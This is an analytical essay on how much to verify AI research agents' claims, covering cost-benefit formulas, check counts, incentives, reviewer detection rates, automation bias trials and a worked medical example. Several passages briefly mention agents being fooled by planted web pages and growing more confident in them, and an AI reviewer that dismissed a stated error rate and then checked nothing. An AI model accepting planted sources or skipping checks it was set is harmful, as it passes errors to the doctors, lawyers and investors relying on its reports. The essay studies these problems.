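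Let ρ be the chance that a claim is right, *V* the value of using a right claim, *D* the damage from using a wrong one and *c* the cost of a check. If a check always finds an error, the average payoffs are:

- Ignore: 0
- Trust: ρ*V* − (1 − ρ)*D*
- Verify: ρ*V* − *c*, because the reader pays for the check and then uses the claim only if it is right

Verifying costs *c* and avoids an average damage of (1 − ρ)*D*. Trusting can therefore be the best choice only if

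ρ ≥ 1 − *c*/*D*.

If a check costs $50 and a wrong claim would do $1,000 of damage, the reader should trust the claim without checking only if it is at least 95% likely to be right. If the damage would be $100,000, the claim should be at least 99.95% likely to be right.

A claim can also be too unlikely to be worth checking, since verifying it beats ignoring it only if ρ*V* is at least *c*. When a right claim is worth $1,000, one with less than a 5% chance of being right isn't worth a $50 check, and the reader should leave it out. If *c* is at least *VD*/(*V* + *D*), no claim is worth verifying. For large *D* this limit is close to *V*, because a check shouldn't cost more than the claim is worth. A doctor who has several good standard treatments may gain so little from a new supplement that she can reasonably ignore it.

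Research agents seem to fall far short of the upper bar of 99.95%. In the test by Onweller and colleagues, the pages cited by the best model supported 77% of its claims. Support isn't the same as truth, but if 77% were also the chance that a claim is right, trusting a claim without checking it would make sense only if an error would do less than about $217 of damage.

In Kuhle's model, the cost of a check also includes the other papers the reader could have checked in the same time. This cost rises as writing gets easier, because there are more papers to check and readers have no more attention to give them. When a check costs $200, a reader with $1,000 at stake trusts a claim unchecked if it is at least 80% likely to be true, down from 95%, and ignores it if it is less than 20% likely, up from 5%. Readers then trust established authors without checking and ignore unknown ones. Kuhle cites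 an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when it named only its Nobel laureate co-author, compared with 65% when it named only a junior one. A reviewer with too many AI reports to read may similarly accept any claim that cites a famous journal, even though an AI agent can misquote a famous journal as easily as a blog.

People seem to consider the stakes when deciding whether to check an AI's answers, but not very consistently. In a survey for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. On average, respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only information that seems obviously false. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, also found that perceived risk influenced whether people verified an answer, though 11% of participants did not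 verify at all.

People may also forget that they can ignore a claim. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which participants could answer a question or withhold judgment. Without AI, they withheld judgment 36% of the time; with AI advice, they almost never did. In a later experiment, putting money at stake did little to make people with AI advice more cautious. Their average confidence was 75.9 without stakes and 73.5 with them, compared with 29.6 and 37.7 for people who had no AI.

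### Checks that miss errors

Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds an error with probability η, Kuhle gives its payoff as

ρ*V* − (1 − ρ)(1 − η)*D* − *c*.

Checking is then better than trusting only if (1 − ρ)η*D* is greater than *c*. It must also be better than ignoring, so its payoff must be above zero.

Take a claim that is worth $1,000 if right and is 98% likely to be right, and a $50 check that finds 70% of errors. (The 70% is an assumption, and the next section gives measured rates.)

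| Damage if wrong | Payoff from trusting | Payoff from one check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $960 | $924 | Trust |
| $10,000 | $780 | $870 | Check |
| $100,000 | −$1,020 | $330 | Check |
| $1,000,000 | −$19,020 | −$5,070 | Ignore |

A single check is the best choice when the damage from a wrong claim is between about $3,600 and $155,000. At $1,000,000, checking is still much better than trusting, but there is a 0.6% chance that the claim is wrong and the check misses the error. That costs $6,000 on average, which is more than the claim is worth, so one check isn't enough to justify using the claim. With a perfect check, the payoff would be $930 however large the damage, so the detection rate matters more as the stakes rise.

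The calculation assumes that checks never reject a correct claim and that only the average result matters. An investor who could lose all his savings should demand more certainty than the formula requires. Harm to a patient also has no agreed monetary value, which is one reason to use a graded scale such as the FDA's, described in the section on medicine.

### How effort grows with the stakes

A reviewer who can't rely on one check can do several. Suppose each $50 check finds 70% of the errors that the earlier ones missed. For the same claim, the best number of checks is:

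| Damage if wrong | Best number of checks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | $960 |
| $10,000 | 1 | $870 |
| $100,000 | 3 | $776 |
| $1,000,000 | 5 | $681 |
| $10,000,000 | 7 | $586 |

With five checks, the claim becomes usable even when $1,000,000 is at stake. Each tenfold increase in damage adds only about two checks.

The general rule takes two lines. Let each unit of effort cost *w* and remove a constant fraction of the remaining errors, so that a share e^(−*kx*) remains after *x* units. The reviewer wants to minimise the sum of the average damage and the cost of checking:

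(1 − ρ)*D*e^(−*kx*) + *wx*.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best effort:

*x* = (1/*k*) ln[*k*(1 − ρ)*D*/*w*].

If this is negative, the optimal effort is zero. Otherwise, it rises with the logarithm of the damage. This is an illustration, because nobody has measured *k* for source review.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives the same law, expressed in minutes of work. In its main example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and repairing it takes ten. For a draft with a 5% chance of an error, the formula gives about 9 minutes of checking if a missed error would add ten hours of work, and about 20 minutes if it would add a hundred.

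Lijo also finds that a more accurate AI doesn't necessarily lead to fewer errors in the finished work. In the example where a missed error causes a ten-hour loss, a reviewer who checks for the best length of time lets an error through in about 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI gets 2% or 30% of them wrong. This is because the reviewer spends less time on the better AI's drafts. The rate of missed errors falls only if the stakes rise, errors take less time to fix, checking gets easier or the AI becomes accurate enough to need no checking.

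The law holds only if repeated effort keeps removing the same fraction of the remaining errors. In the worst case, repeating the same check never finds the error. For example, the doctor won't learn that the manufacturer left out the placebo group by rereading a blog's claim about a supplement. If one error in ten can't be found by repeating the check, the claim in the tables is never worth using once the damage exceeds about $490,000, even if further checks of the same kind are free. The reviewer should then use a different kind of check, such as reading the trial itself, or leave the claim out.

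Lijo tested part of his model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from US company filings, and some briefs had one figure deliberately wrong. The reviewer was told to count three minutes lost for each lookup and ten hours lost for each missed error, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

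The reviewer made more lookups on average when told that the error rate was higher. But 96% of its reviews checked either nothing or everything, and it switched from nothing to everything at a stated error rate between 2% and 5%. The average therefore rose roughly as the law predicts, but the number of lookups in individual reviews did not. Unlike the search in the formula, this one could also be completed. One lookup caught 32% of the wrong figures, three caught 48% and nine caught them all. This is a small, single-author study of one model that was told its costs, so it shows little about how people check.

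### If the reviewer misjudges the AI

All these rules need an estimate of ρ, which may be wrong. In another part of Lijo's experiment, 30% of the drafts had an error, but the reviewer was told the rate was 3%. The reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure, so the extra errors came entirely from checking less.

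A warning to treat the stated track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. A disclaimer that AI "may make mistakes" could similarly fail with human readers if it doesn't lead them to open any sources.

Overestimating an AI's reliability is worse than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes per draft, counting the damage from missed errors. That figure applies when more than about 8.5% of drafts have an error. A reviewer who thinks the AI is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes per draft, all of it on needless checking. A reviewer who is unsure how reliable a research agent is should therefore assume its reliability is at the low end of the plausible range.

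### Random and targeted checks

Suppose a report has 60 citations, of which 14 are invented. These numbers come from the Flycatcher case, described in the section on law. If a reviewer opens ten citations at random, the chance that all ten are real is

(46/60) × (45/59) × … × (37/51) = 5.4%.

She therefore finds at least one invented citation about 95% of the time, and finding one is reason enough to open all the others.

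Random checks are much worse at finding a single planted source. A reader who opens ten of 60 sources at random has only a 17% chance of opening the planted one, and would have to open 57 to reach 95%. The chance of detecting it is lower still, because opening a planted page may not expose it.

If all ten citations are sound, the "rule of three" gives a rough upper limit on the report's error rate. When *n* randomly chosen citations all pass, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. For ten checks that is 30%, or 26% by the exact formula for a large pool. Ten clean checks cannot quite rule out, at 95% confidence, that 14 of this report's 60 citations are invented, because a report with 14 invented citations would pass all ten checks 5.4% of the time. The rule also assumes that each check would catch an error if there were one.

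By this arithmetic, it is hard to justify trusting an agent unchecked. Showing that at least 95% of its claims are right takes about 60 checks that find no error, and showing that 99.95% are right takes about 6,000. In Lijo's experiment, a smaller Claude model wrote 140 briefs without an error of its own. If the briefs count as independent, its error rate was below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Checking became worthwhile at 4.5%, so skipping the review would have been reasonable. But this applies only to that model and task, and a research agent's record on business questions would not justify trusting it about drug doses.

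Targeted checking starts with the claim the decision depends on. With the same 2% chance of error and 70% detection rate, checking a background fact with $100 at stake avoids $1.40 of damage on average, while checking the decisive claim, with $100,000 at stake, avoids $1,400. If five of the 60 citations support that claim, ten random checks will on average include fewer than one of them. A reviewer with time for ten checks should therefore check those five first, then choose the other five at random.

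The random checks are still worth making because they help the reviewer estimate how reliable the agent is overall. They may also reveal a problem in a claim she wrongly thought unimportant. In law, deciding what to check is simpler because a lawyer has to read every authority she cites.

### Whose damage counts

In practice, the reviewer usually does the work of checking, and the patient or client suffers most of the damage from errors. The formulas assume that one person, the reader, bears both.

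Suppose a wrong claim would cost a client $100,000 but cost the reviewer only $1,000 in lost business. If the claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and a check catches 70% of errors, a $50 check saves the client $1,400 on average but saves the reviewer only $14, so she won't do it if she considers only her own interests. She would need to bear about $3,600 of the damage, or 3.6%, before the check paid off for her. A rational reviewer can therefore check too little, although many professionals care about their clients, which has the same effect as bearing more of the loss.

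*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses this gap for a worker and an institution. The worker can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, with or without verifying the result. In the paper's illustrative example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%.

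In one example, a task requires 2.5 in effort by hand, and the worker is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. The worker's payoff is 2.0 from working by hand and 3.1 from delegating without checking, so the worker delegates. The institution's payoff, after subtracting 30% of the worker's effort, falls from 6.75 to 4.9.

The best choice in this model is to delegate every task or none, so a small change can cause an abrupt switch from careful manual work to unchecked delegation. A better AI can even make the institution worse off if it leads workers who are efficient by hand but poor at checking to delegate their work.

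The model shows that the gap can cause harm, but not how often it does. Part of the result follows from Huang and colleagues' assumption that the institution has more at stake. They fitted the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI, and they state that this is not a validation. The clinician got 17 cases fully right alone and 15 with AI, while the AI alone got 14 right. The two-case difference between the clinician's scores could easily be due to chance. The clinician also saw the AI's output as part of the study, so the data don't show whether clinicians would choose to delegate. The model also fits source review imperfectly, because in the model a worker who finds an error redoes the task, while a doctor reviewing sources can ignore the claim.

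### Sanctions and rewards for checking

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, argues that sanctions can get people to check AI-written work. Courts have punished lawyers for citing invented cases, and Cao claims that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the penalties for not checking outweigh the effort of checking.

This logic holds if missed errors are discovered. In the example above, a sanction has to add about $2,600 to the reviewer's expected loss from a missed error before she will check. That takes a penalty of about $5,100 if half of missed errors are discovered, and about $51,000 if only 5% are. An opposing lawyer is quite likely to discover an invented case, but a patient whose supplement doesn't work will probably never trace the advice to a bad citation, so sanctions should work less well for that kind of error.

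*Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), a theoretical model of academic peer review, reaches a similar conclusion. Reviewers are less inclined to let AI do their work when detection is more likely or the penalty is larger. But if the expected penalty is high enough, the less conscientious reviewers turn down the work. By analogy, heavy sanctions might lead some professionals to avoid AI reports instead of checking them, which would also protect clients but give up the benefit of the reports.

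Cao's evidence that sanctions make lawyers check more is thin. The paper cites a 2023 sanctions decision and a court order requiring lawyers to disclose AI use, but gives no figures on how much lawyers checked before and after. It also cites an examination of 300 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, at least 50 of which contained invented citations that three to five expert reviewers had missed. Peer reviewers risk little by missing an error, so this fits the argument that people check more when they face consequences. But Cao attributes the failure to the volume of papers, and the figures don't show which explanation is right. For medicine, Cao argues that concern for patient safety keeps clinicians checking. The cited studies show that clinicians review AI-written documents as part of the workflow, but not that they review them carefully.

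The threat of losing customers can also act as a sanction on companies that sell AI answers. In the model in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025), a company with no future business to lose does no checking, and companies check more when more of their customers have a lot at stake. Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that services for law and medicine will be more carefully verified. However, the model assumes that customers notice a wrong answer immediately and leave. A lawyer will notice when an opponent exposes an invented case, but an investor whose token falls in price may blame the market instead of the AI's answer.

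Penalties and bonuses based on accuracy also give a worker less reason to check as an AI's errors become rarer. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that, for a general class of payment rules, the payment needed to keep the worker checking then grows without limit. In the example, when 98% of claims are right, the reviewer must stand to lose about $3,600 from a missed error before she will check. When 99.98% are right, that figure rises to about $357,000.

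Checks also become less valuable to the client, so this isn't always a concern. At 99.98% accuracy, a $50 check on a claim with $100,000 at stake saves the client only $14 on average, so it isn't worth making. With $1,000,000 at stake, the check saves $140 on average and is still worth making. The problem is therefore most serious for rare errors that do great damage.

Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of tasks and paying workers a bonus for correcting them. The incentive to check then depends on how often the employer plants errors, regardless of how accurate the AI is. If a law firm planted a false claim in 5% of checks and its reviewers found 70% of them, a bonus of about $1,430 for each one found would, on average, cover the $50 cost of each check. Yin and colleagues developed the scheme mainly for labelling data, where a planted error that is never removed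 does limited harm. A law firm would have to make the planted claims look like an agent's real mistakes and remove all of them before the report reached a client.

An employer can also pay for the checking itself. In the model by Huang and colleagues, a reward for visible verification leads more workers to verify and reduces the harm from unchecked delegation, though the effect depends on the worker's ability. But an employer who can see that a reviewer opened a link still can't tell whether she read the page. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that people and AI together got better results when bonuses targeted the cases where human judgment adds the most, but people completed fewer tasks.

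## What review costs and what it catches

The worked examples so far assumed that a check costs $50 and finds 70% of errors. Few studies have measured either figure for research reports, but experiments with finance documents, doctoral researchers and doctors give a rough idea of both.

### How much of the output needs checking

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured the review burden, the share of a system's output that a person must still check to keep errors below a stated limit. Ahuja gave four language models six kinds of document work from regulated finance, such as extracting fees from fund documents, screening names against a list and summarising a filing. Each model did each task three times in three set-ups, producing 5,093 scored elements, such as one fee or one claim in a summary.

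In the plain set-up, the model only had to do the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each element, state its confidence, and decline to answer when the document didn't contain the answer. The third added a self-verification pass, in which the model checked its output against the source and corrected it.

The limit allowed unchecked errors in at most 1% of elements. A reviewer starts with the elements the model is least sure of and stops at a set confidence level. Ahuja chose this level using the known errors in half of the cases, then tested it on the other half. Suppose the first half has 200 elements, so two errors may go unchecked. If the 110 elements with a stated confidence of 90% or more include two errors, the reviewer can skip those 110 and check the other 90. On new documents she would again skip everything at 90% or above, but she would stay within the limit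 only if confident errors are as rare there as in the first half.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Share to check, threshold set in advance | Share to check, with hindsight | Limit held | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 37.5% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 48.8% | 40.0% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| The same, with self-verification | 94.8% | 43.5% | 47.0% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

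In the plain set-up, a reviewer has to check everything because she has no confidence figures to help her decide what to skip. The hindsight column shows how little she could have checked if she had known where the errors were. Studies that report only this figure understate the work, because a real reviewer has to choose a threshold before she knows this. Ahuja puts the real work at about 2.7 times the hindsight figure, but that is true only of the plain set-up. With citations and confidence figures, the reviewer has to check 48.8%, compared with 40.0% in hindsight.

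With self-verification, the threshold set in advance required less checking than the one chosen in hindsight (44% against 49%), probably because it was sometimes too lenient and let too many errors through. The difference may therefore not be a real saving. Ahuja writes that only self-verification broke the error limit, but the second set-up also broke it in 3 of 20 cases. Self-verification did not make the output more accurate. Compared with the plain set-up, accuracy rose in 4 combinations of model and task and fell in 11, a difference that could be due to chance. Self-verification did slightly raise the share of cited passages that appear in the source, from 93.3% to 95.2%.

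The 49% is an average over very different tasks. In the second set-up, stated confidence separated right from wrong elements with an AUROC of only 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average AUROC was 0.52 for summaries of real filings with citations, the task most like writing a research report. A reviewer who skips half of a research report because the agent states high confidence in it may therefore miss about as many errors as one who skips half at random.

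The study has other limits. Ahuja worked alone, tested only four models on six tasks, and used computer-generated documents for four of the tasks. Those documents were cleaner than real ones, so the burden is probably higher in practice. One answer in the scoring key was also wrong, and two models lost marks for correct answers until Ahuja fixed it.

None of the documents contained planted material, so the study can't show whether confidence would expose it. It probably wouldn't, because an agent that accepts a planted claim is unlikely to report low confidence in it, and the agents in Salesforce's test became more confident after finding a planted page. A reviewer who sorts claims by confidence would then skip the planted one.

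### How often reviewers catch errors

Ahuja's calculation also assumes that a person who checks an element always notices an error in it. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on reports from research agents, including OpenAI's and Google's. They recruited doctoral researchers to check claims in reports on their own specialties. The claims included 143 hidden tests, and the team had inserted an error in 120 of them, such as a misattributed citation or a reversed cause and effect. Full payment depended on passing the tests.

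The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, which implies that they caught between 53% and 73% of the inserted errors, depending on how many sound claims they wrongly rejected. The 70% in the worked examples is therefore near the top of the range for motivated experts.

Busy doctors seem to do worse. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these errors, and only one physician dealt with all four, yet 90% called the drafts trustworthy. According to Epocrates, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The miss rate rests on only four errors, and the drafts had no citations for the physicians to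 check.

A detection rate of one third would change the earlier calculations a lot. For the claim worth $1,000 with a 2% chance of error, a single $50 check would be the best choice if the possible damage is between about $7,500 and $70,000, instead of between $3,600 and $155,000. In Ahuja's second set-up, if 1% of elements were unchecked errors and reviewers caught a third of the other errors, about 3.8% of elements would still be wrong.

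Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgment or the evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

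Blinded reviewers gave the physicians' diagnostic reasoning an average score of 84.9% with sound recommendations and 73.3% with the set that contained errors, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment. The share of cases with the right first-choice diagnosis was also 18.3 points lower in the group given errors. If the whole gap in reasoning scores arose in the three cases with errors, it was about 28 points in those cases. That figure is an average over all participants, though NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. Because the comparison group also had AI advice, the trial measures the harm from wrong advice but doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without AI.

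Results vary widely in older experiments with image-reading software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one in only 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

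Some evidence from real clinics also suggests that specialists don't copy a chatbot's text wholesale. In the trial described in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment before seeing the patient. A classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of specialists who did not receive one. But the trial did not plant errors in the assessments, so it doesn't show how many the specialists would have caught.

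### What citations do to trust

Citations should make errors easier to catch if readers open them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in each answer. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the citations were links taken at random from other people's questions.

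People trusted answers with relevant citations most, answers with random citations less, and answers without citations least. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and 58% of those who saw citations never checked any. A "check" meant moving the mouse over the citation number to see the web address, so even fewer people can have read a source. Those who checked trusted the answer less, probably because doubt leads people to check. Participants had nothing at stake in these questions, and a doctor or lawyer at work would presumably open more links.

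Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI tool's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks. They had to judge whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could change their own answers.

The tool raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Reading the passages also helped in judging whether the tool was right. It answered correctly on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting passage and on 65.8% of the others.

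The harm came when a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. Among physicians who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the tool, 23 of 25 kept their own answer when no passage seemed to support the tool's. When a passage did seem to support the tool's answer, only 8 of 23 kept their own. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence needed to answer the question.

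These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supporting passages at random. Harder questions might both produce more convincing passages and leave physicians less certain. The researchers also withheld the names of the sources and told the physicians not to look anything up, which ruled out several of the checks in a source review. Still, the result suggests that reviewers should decide, before opening a link, what the page would have to state for the claim to be true. For the migraine supplement, the page would have to report a comparison with placebo at the recommended dose, so a page that only discusses magnesium and migraine would no longer pass.

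### The hours in a 60-citation report

Few published timings exist for checking a single claim, and those from medicine and research differ by a factor of ten. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, a session was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, or about a minute and a half each. In that time, a physician answered the question alone and read up to five passages with the relevant sentences already highlighted.

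At the other extreme, *DeepFact* took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 claims. The first pass accounted for 65.5% of the experts' time on the main test set. If that share applies throughout, a first check took about 17 minutes per claim. These experts compared claims with the wider literature, not just with the cited page, and a single difficult claim could take hours. (At 17 minutes, a $50 check corresponds to an hourly rate of about $180.)

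Suppose a report has 60 citations, each supporting one claim, and the decision depends on five of those claims. A reviewer might spend 17 minutes on each of the five and 3 minutes on each of the other 55. The 3 minutes is a guess. It is double the faster figure because nobody will have highlighted the passage for her.

| How the reviewer checks | Minutes per citation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim against a highlighted passage | 1.6 | 1.6 hours |
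| Five claims against the literature, 55 against the cited page | 17 and 3 | 4.2 hours |
| Every claim against the literature | 17 | 17 hours |

The middle row is the most realistic for a fairly important decision. It leaves out the search for omitted alternatives, which could easily add another hour. It also assumes the reviewer stays equally alert throughout. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, people checked the first several claims carefully but got worse as the session went on, which is another reason to start with the five claims that matter.

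### Whether review uses up the time saved

Critics of AI tools often argue that checking uses up the time the tool saves. (The section on law covers this argument as it applies to legal practice.) The clearest support comes from short tasks. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per message, so a reply takes nearly five minutes. A minute and a half spent looking up one claim would be more than four times the saving.

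Many drafts also go unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, which gave staff more text to look through. A Dartmouth team analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and concluded that drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

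AI saves little time in diagnostic work either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians averaged 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, and scored 76% and 74% respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a later trial on managing patients' care, in which physicians with GPT-4 took longer but scored higher, so the extra time may have been worthwhile.

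The opposing view is that better tools can make review fast enough. In *DeepFact*, the specialists went through three further rounds in which AI verifiers gave a verdict on each claim, with evidence, and the specialists decided whether to accept it. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. The three rounds together took about half as long as the first pass because the specialists had to review only disagreements. In the first of these rounds, when the verifier was wrong and the specialist had been right, the specialist kept the right answer about 83% of the time, which suggests they were not just deferring to the software.

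One of these verifiers cost about $1.16 per claim to run, or $70 for 60 claims, far less than the expert time would cost. Some of the gain may come from seeing the same claims again. The verifier also searches the open web, so like other automated fact-checkers, it could accept a planted page.

A randomized trial gives more direct evidence that a warning from other models helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, averaged from three models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, although the confidence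 interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. It is unclear which aid helped, because they received both together.

Showing the agent's work may also help. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians made fewer mistakes about when to trust a model if its reasoning included tool use they could verify. They still trusted some wrong answers and rejected some right ones.

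Which side is right depends mainly on how long it takes to check a claim compared with finding it. Ahuja argues that a tool is worthwhile even with full review if checking takes much less time than doing the work. The best example is extracting fixed fields from a document. Comparing twelve terms from a long fund document with their cited passages is much quicker than finding them, and the models in Ahuja's test made no errors on this task. A lawyer who asks for every notice deadline in a stack of contracts is in a similar position, but she also has to look for deadlines the tool missed.

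Review saves much less effort when the checker has to repeat the work, such as adding up transactions again to check a balance. In Ahuja's test, average accuracy was about 80% for reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions and 88% for comparing terms across several filings. One model scored 93% over all six tasks but only 32% on reconciliation, so good results on easy tasks don't justify skipping review of the hard ones.

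Some claims in a research report are much easier to check than others. An investor can quickly check a revenue figure against a filing, but checking whether one payments company is a better investment than another means redoing much of the analysis. If a 60-citation report would have taken him three days to write, spending four hours reviewing an AI's version is worthwhile. A doctor with a single question about migraine would probably save time by opening a treatment guideline first.

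## Medicine: from a recommendation to the guideline, the label and the trial

A doctor can harm a patient by following a report that accurately cites a real, well-run trial. The trial may have enrolled a different kind of patient or used a dose that is unsafe for this one. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a 2026 article on AI and health misinformation, checking a source includes judging whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and intended action, as well as whether it exists and supports the claim. Adequacy depends on the study's design and date, the people it covered and the authority of the institution behind it.

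### Checking a branded drug

In another invented example, the doctor's migraine patient now agrees to try a prescription drug. He has migraine on five days a month and reduced kidney function. An AI report recommends a new branded tablet at 60 mg a day and states that it cut migraine days by at least half in 45% of patients. The report links to a trial in a respected journal, and the dose and figure match.

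| Check | Where she looks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The drug regulator's website | The maximum is 30 mg a day for people with reduced kidney function |
| Guideline | The national specialist society | Doctors should offer the tablet only after two older drugs have failed, and he has tried one |
| Patient | The trial's entry criteria | Participants had at least eight migraine days a month and healthy kidneys |
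| Dose | The trial's methods | 60 mg a day, as in the report |
| Outcome | The trial's results and registration | 45% improved on the tablet and 30% on placebo, over 12 weeks |
| Funding | The end of the paper | The manufacturer paid for the trial and employs three of its authors |
| Retraction | The journal's own page for the paper | No notice |

The cited source exists and supports the claim, but a doctor who checked only that would have prescribed twice the maximum dose. The label is a good place to start because it takes a few minutes to read and can rule a drug out, but it doesn't show whether the drug is better than the alternatives.

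The trial doesn't show this either, because it compared the tablet only with placebo. For every 100 patients in each group, 15 more improved on the tablet than on placebo. An older drug might do as well, which is why she needs the guideline. Guidelines can lag behind the evidence, so if the report and the guideline disagree, she should check whether the guideline panel had seen the trial.

Manufacturers commonly pay for the trials of their own new drugs, so the manufacturer's funding is a weak reason to reject this one. It does justify comparing the published outcome with the one in the trial's registration, in case the researchers switched to a measure that made the drug look better. She should look for a retraction on the journal's own page because copies on other websites may not carry the notice.

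The guideline and label should also come from her own country. In *Promise or Precaution*, 11 clinicians in six countries rated 80 answers from OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians. They judged about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate. But answers to searches from the United States matched treatment guidelines better than answers to searches from elsewhere, even though every query gave the clinician's location. The raters also wrote the study, and they describe the comparison as exploratory. In *OpenEvidence*, a review of the tool, the librarians Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) also found that it often answers as if the user were American.

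### Studies of medical citations

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a program called SourceCheckup to check the sources that seven models, since replaced by newer ones, cited when answering 800 medical questions. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one.

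These two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported, rather than about half. A doctor who finds one unsupported statement should therefore check the rest of that answer more closely.

Web search reduced invented sources much more than it reduced unsupported statements. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, four of the five models in an earlier version of the study often gave invalid web addresses. The fifth, which searched before writing, did not, but up to 30% of its statements still lacked support.

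Results from 2026 also suggest that a good search tool rarely invents medical references. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts. It confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but it did not test whether the references supported the claims. The answers averaged 33 references each, far more than a doctor can open between appointments.

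Research agents have a worse record. In *DeepER-Med*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared a medical research agent of the same name, developed at the US National Institutes of Health, with OpenAI Deep Research, OpenEvidence and Google's AI Mode. Eleven specialists contributed 100 questions and judged the answers without knowing which system had produced them. The specialists found that the competing systems sometimes cited fabricated references. DeepER-Med takes its references directly from databases such as PubMed, an index of medical papers. This should prevent it from inventing references, but not from misreading them.

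The specialists favoured DeepER-Med on the relevance of its references in 81 cases, compared with 59 for the strongest competitor. They rated its answers highly accurate in 77 cases, compared with 69. With only 100 questions, the gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The developers were also testing their own system. Only 24 of the questions were clinical, while 54 concerned basic biology.

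In 27 cases, the specialists preferred DeepER-Med's answer because it pointed out connections they considered new. Such connections may be valuable to a researcher, but a doctor should treat a new connection between a drug and a disease as a hypothesis until someone has tested it in patients.

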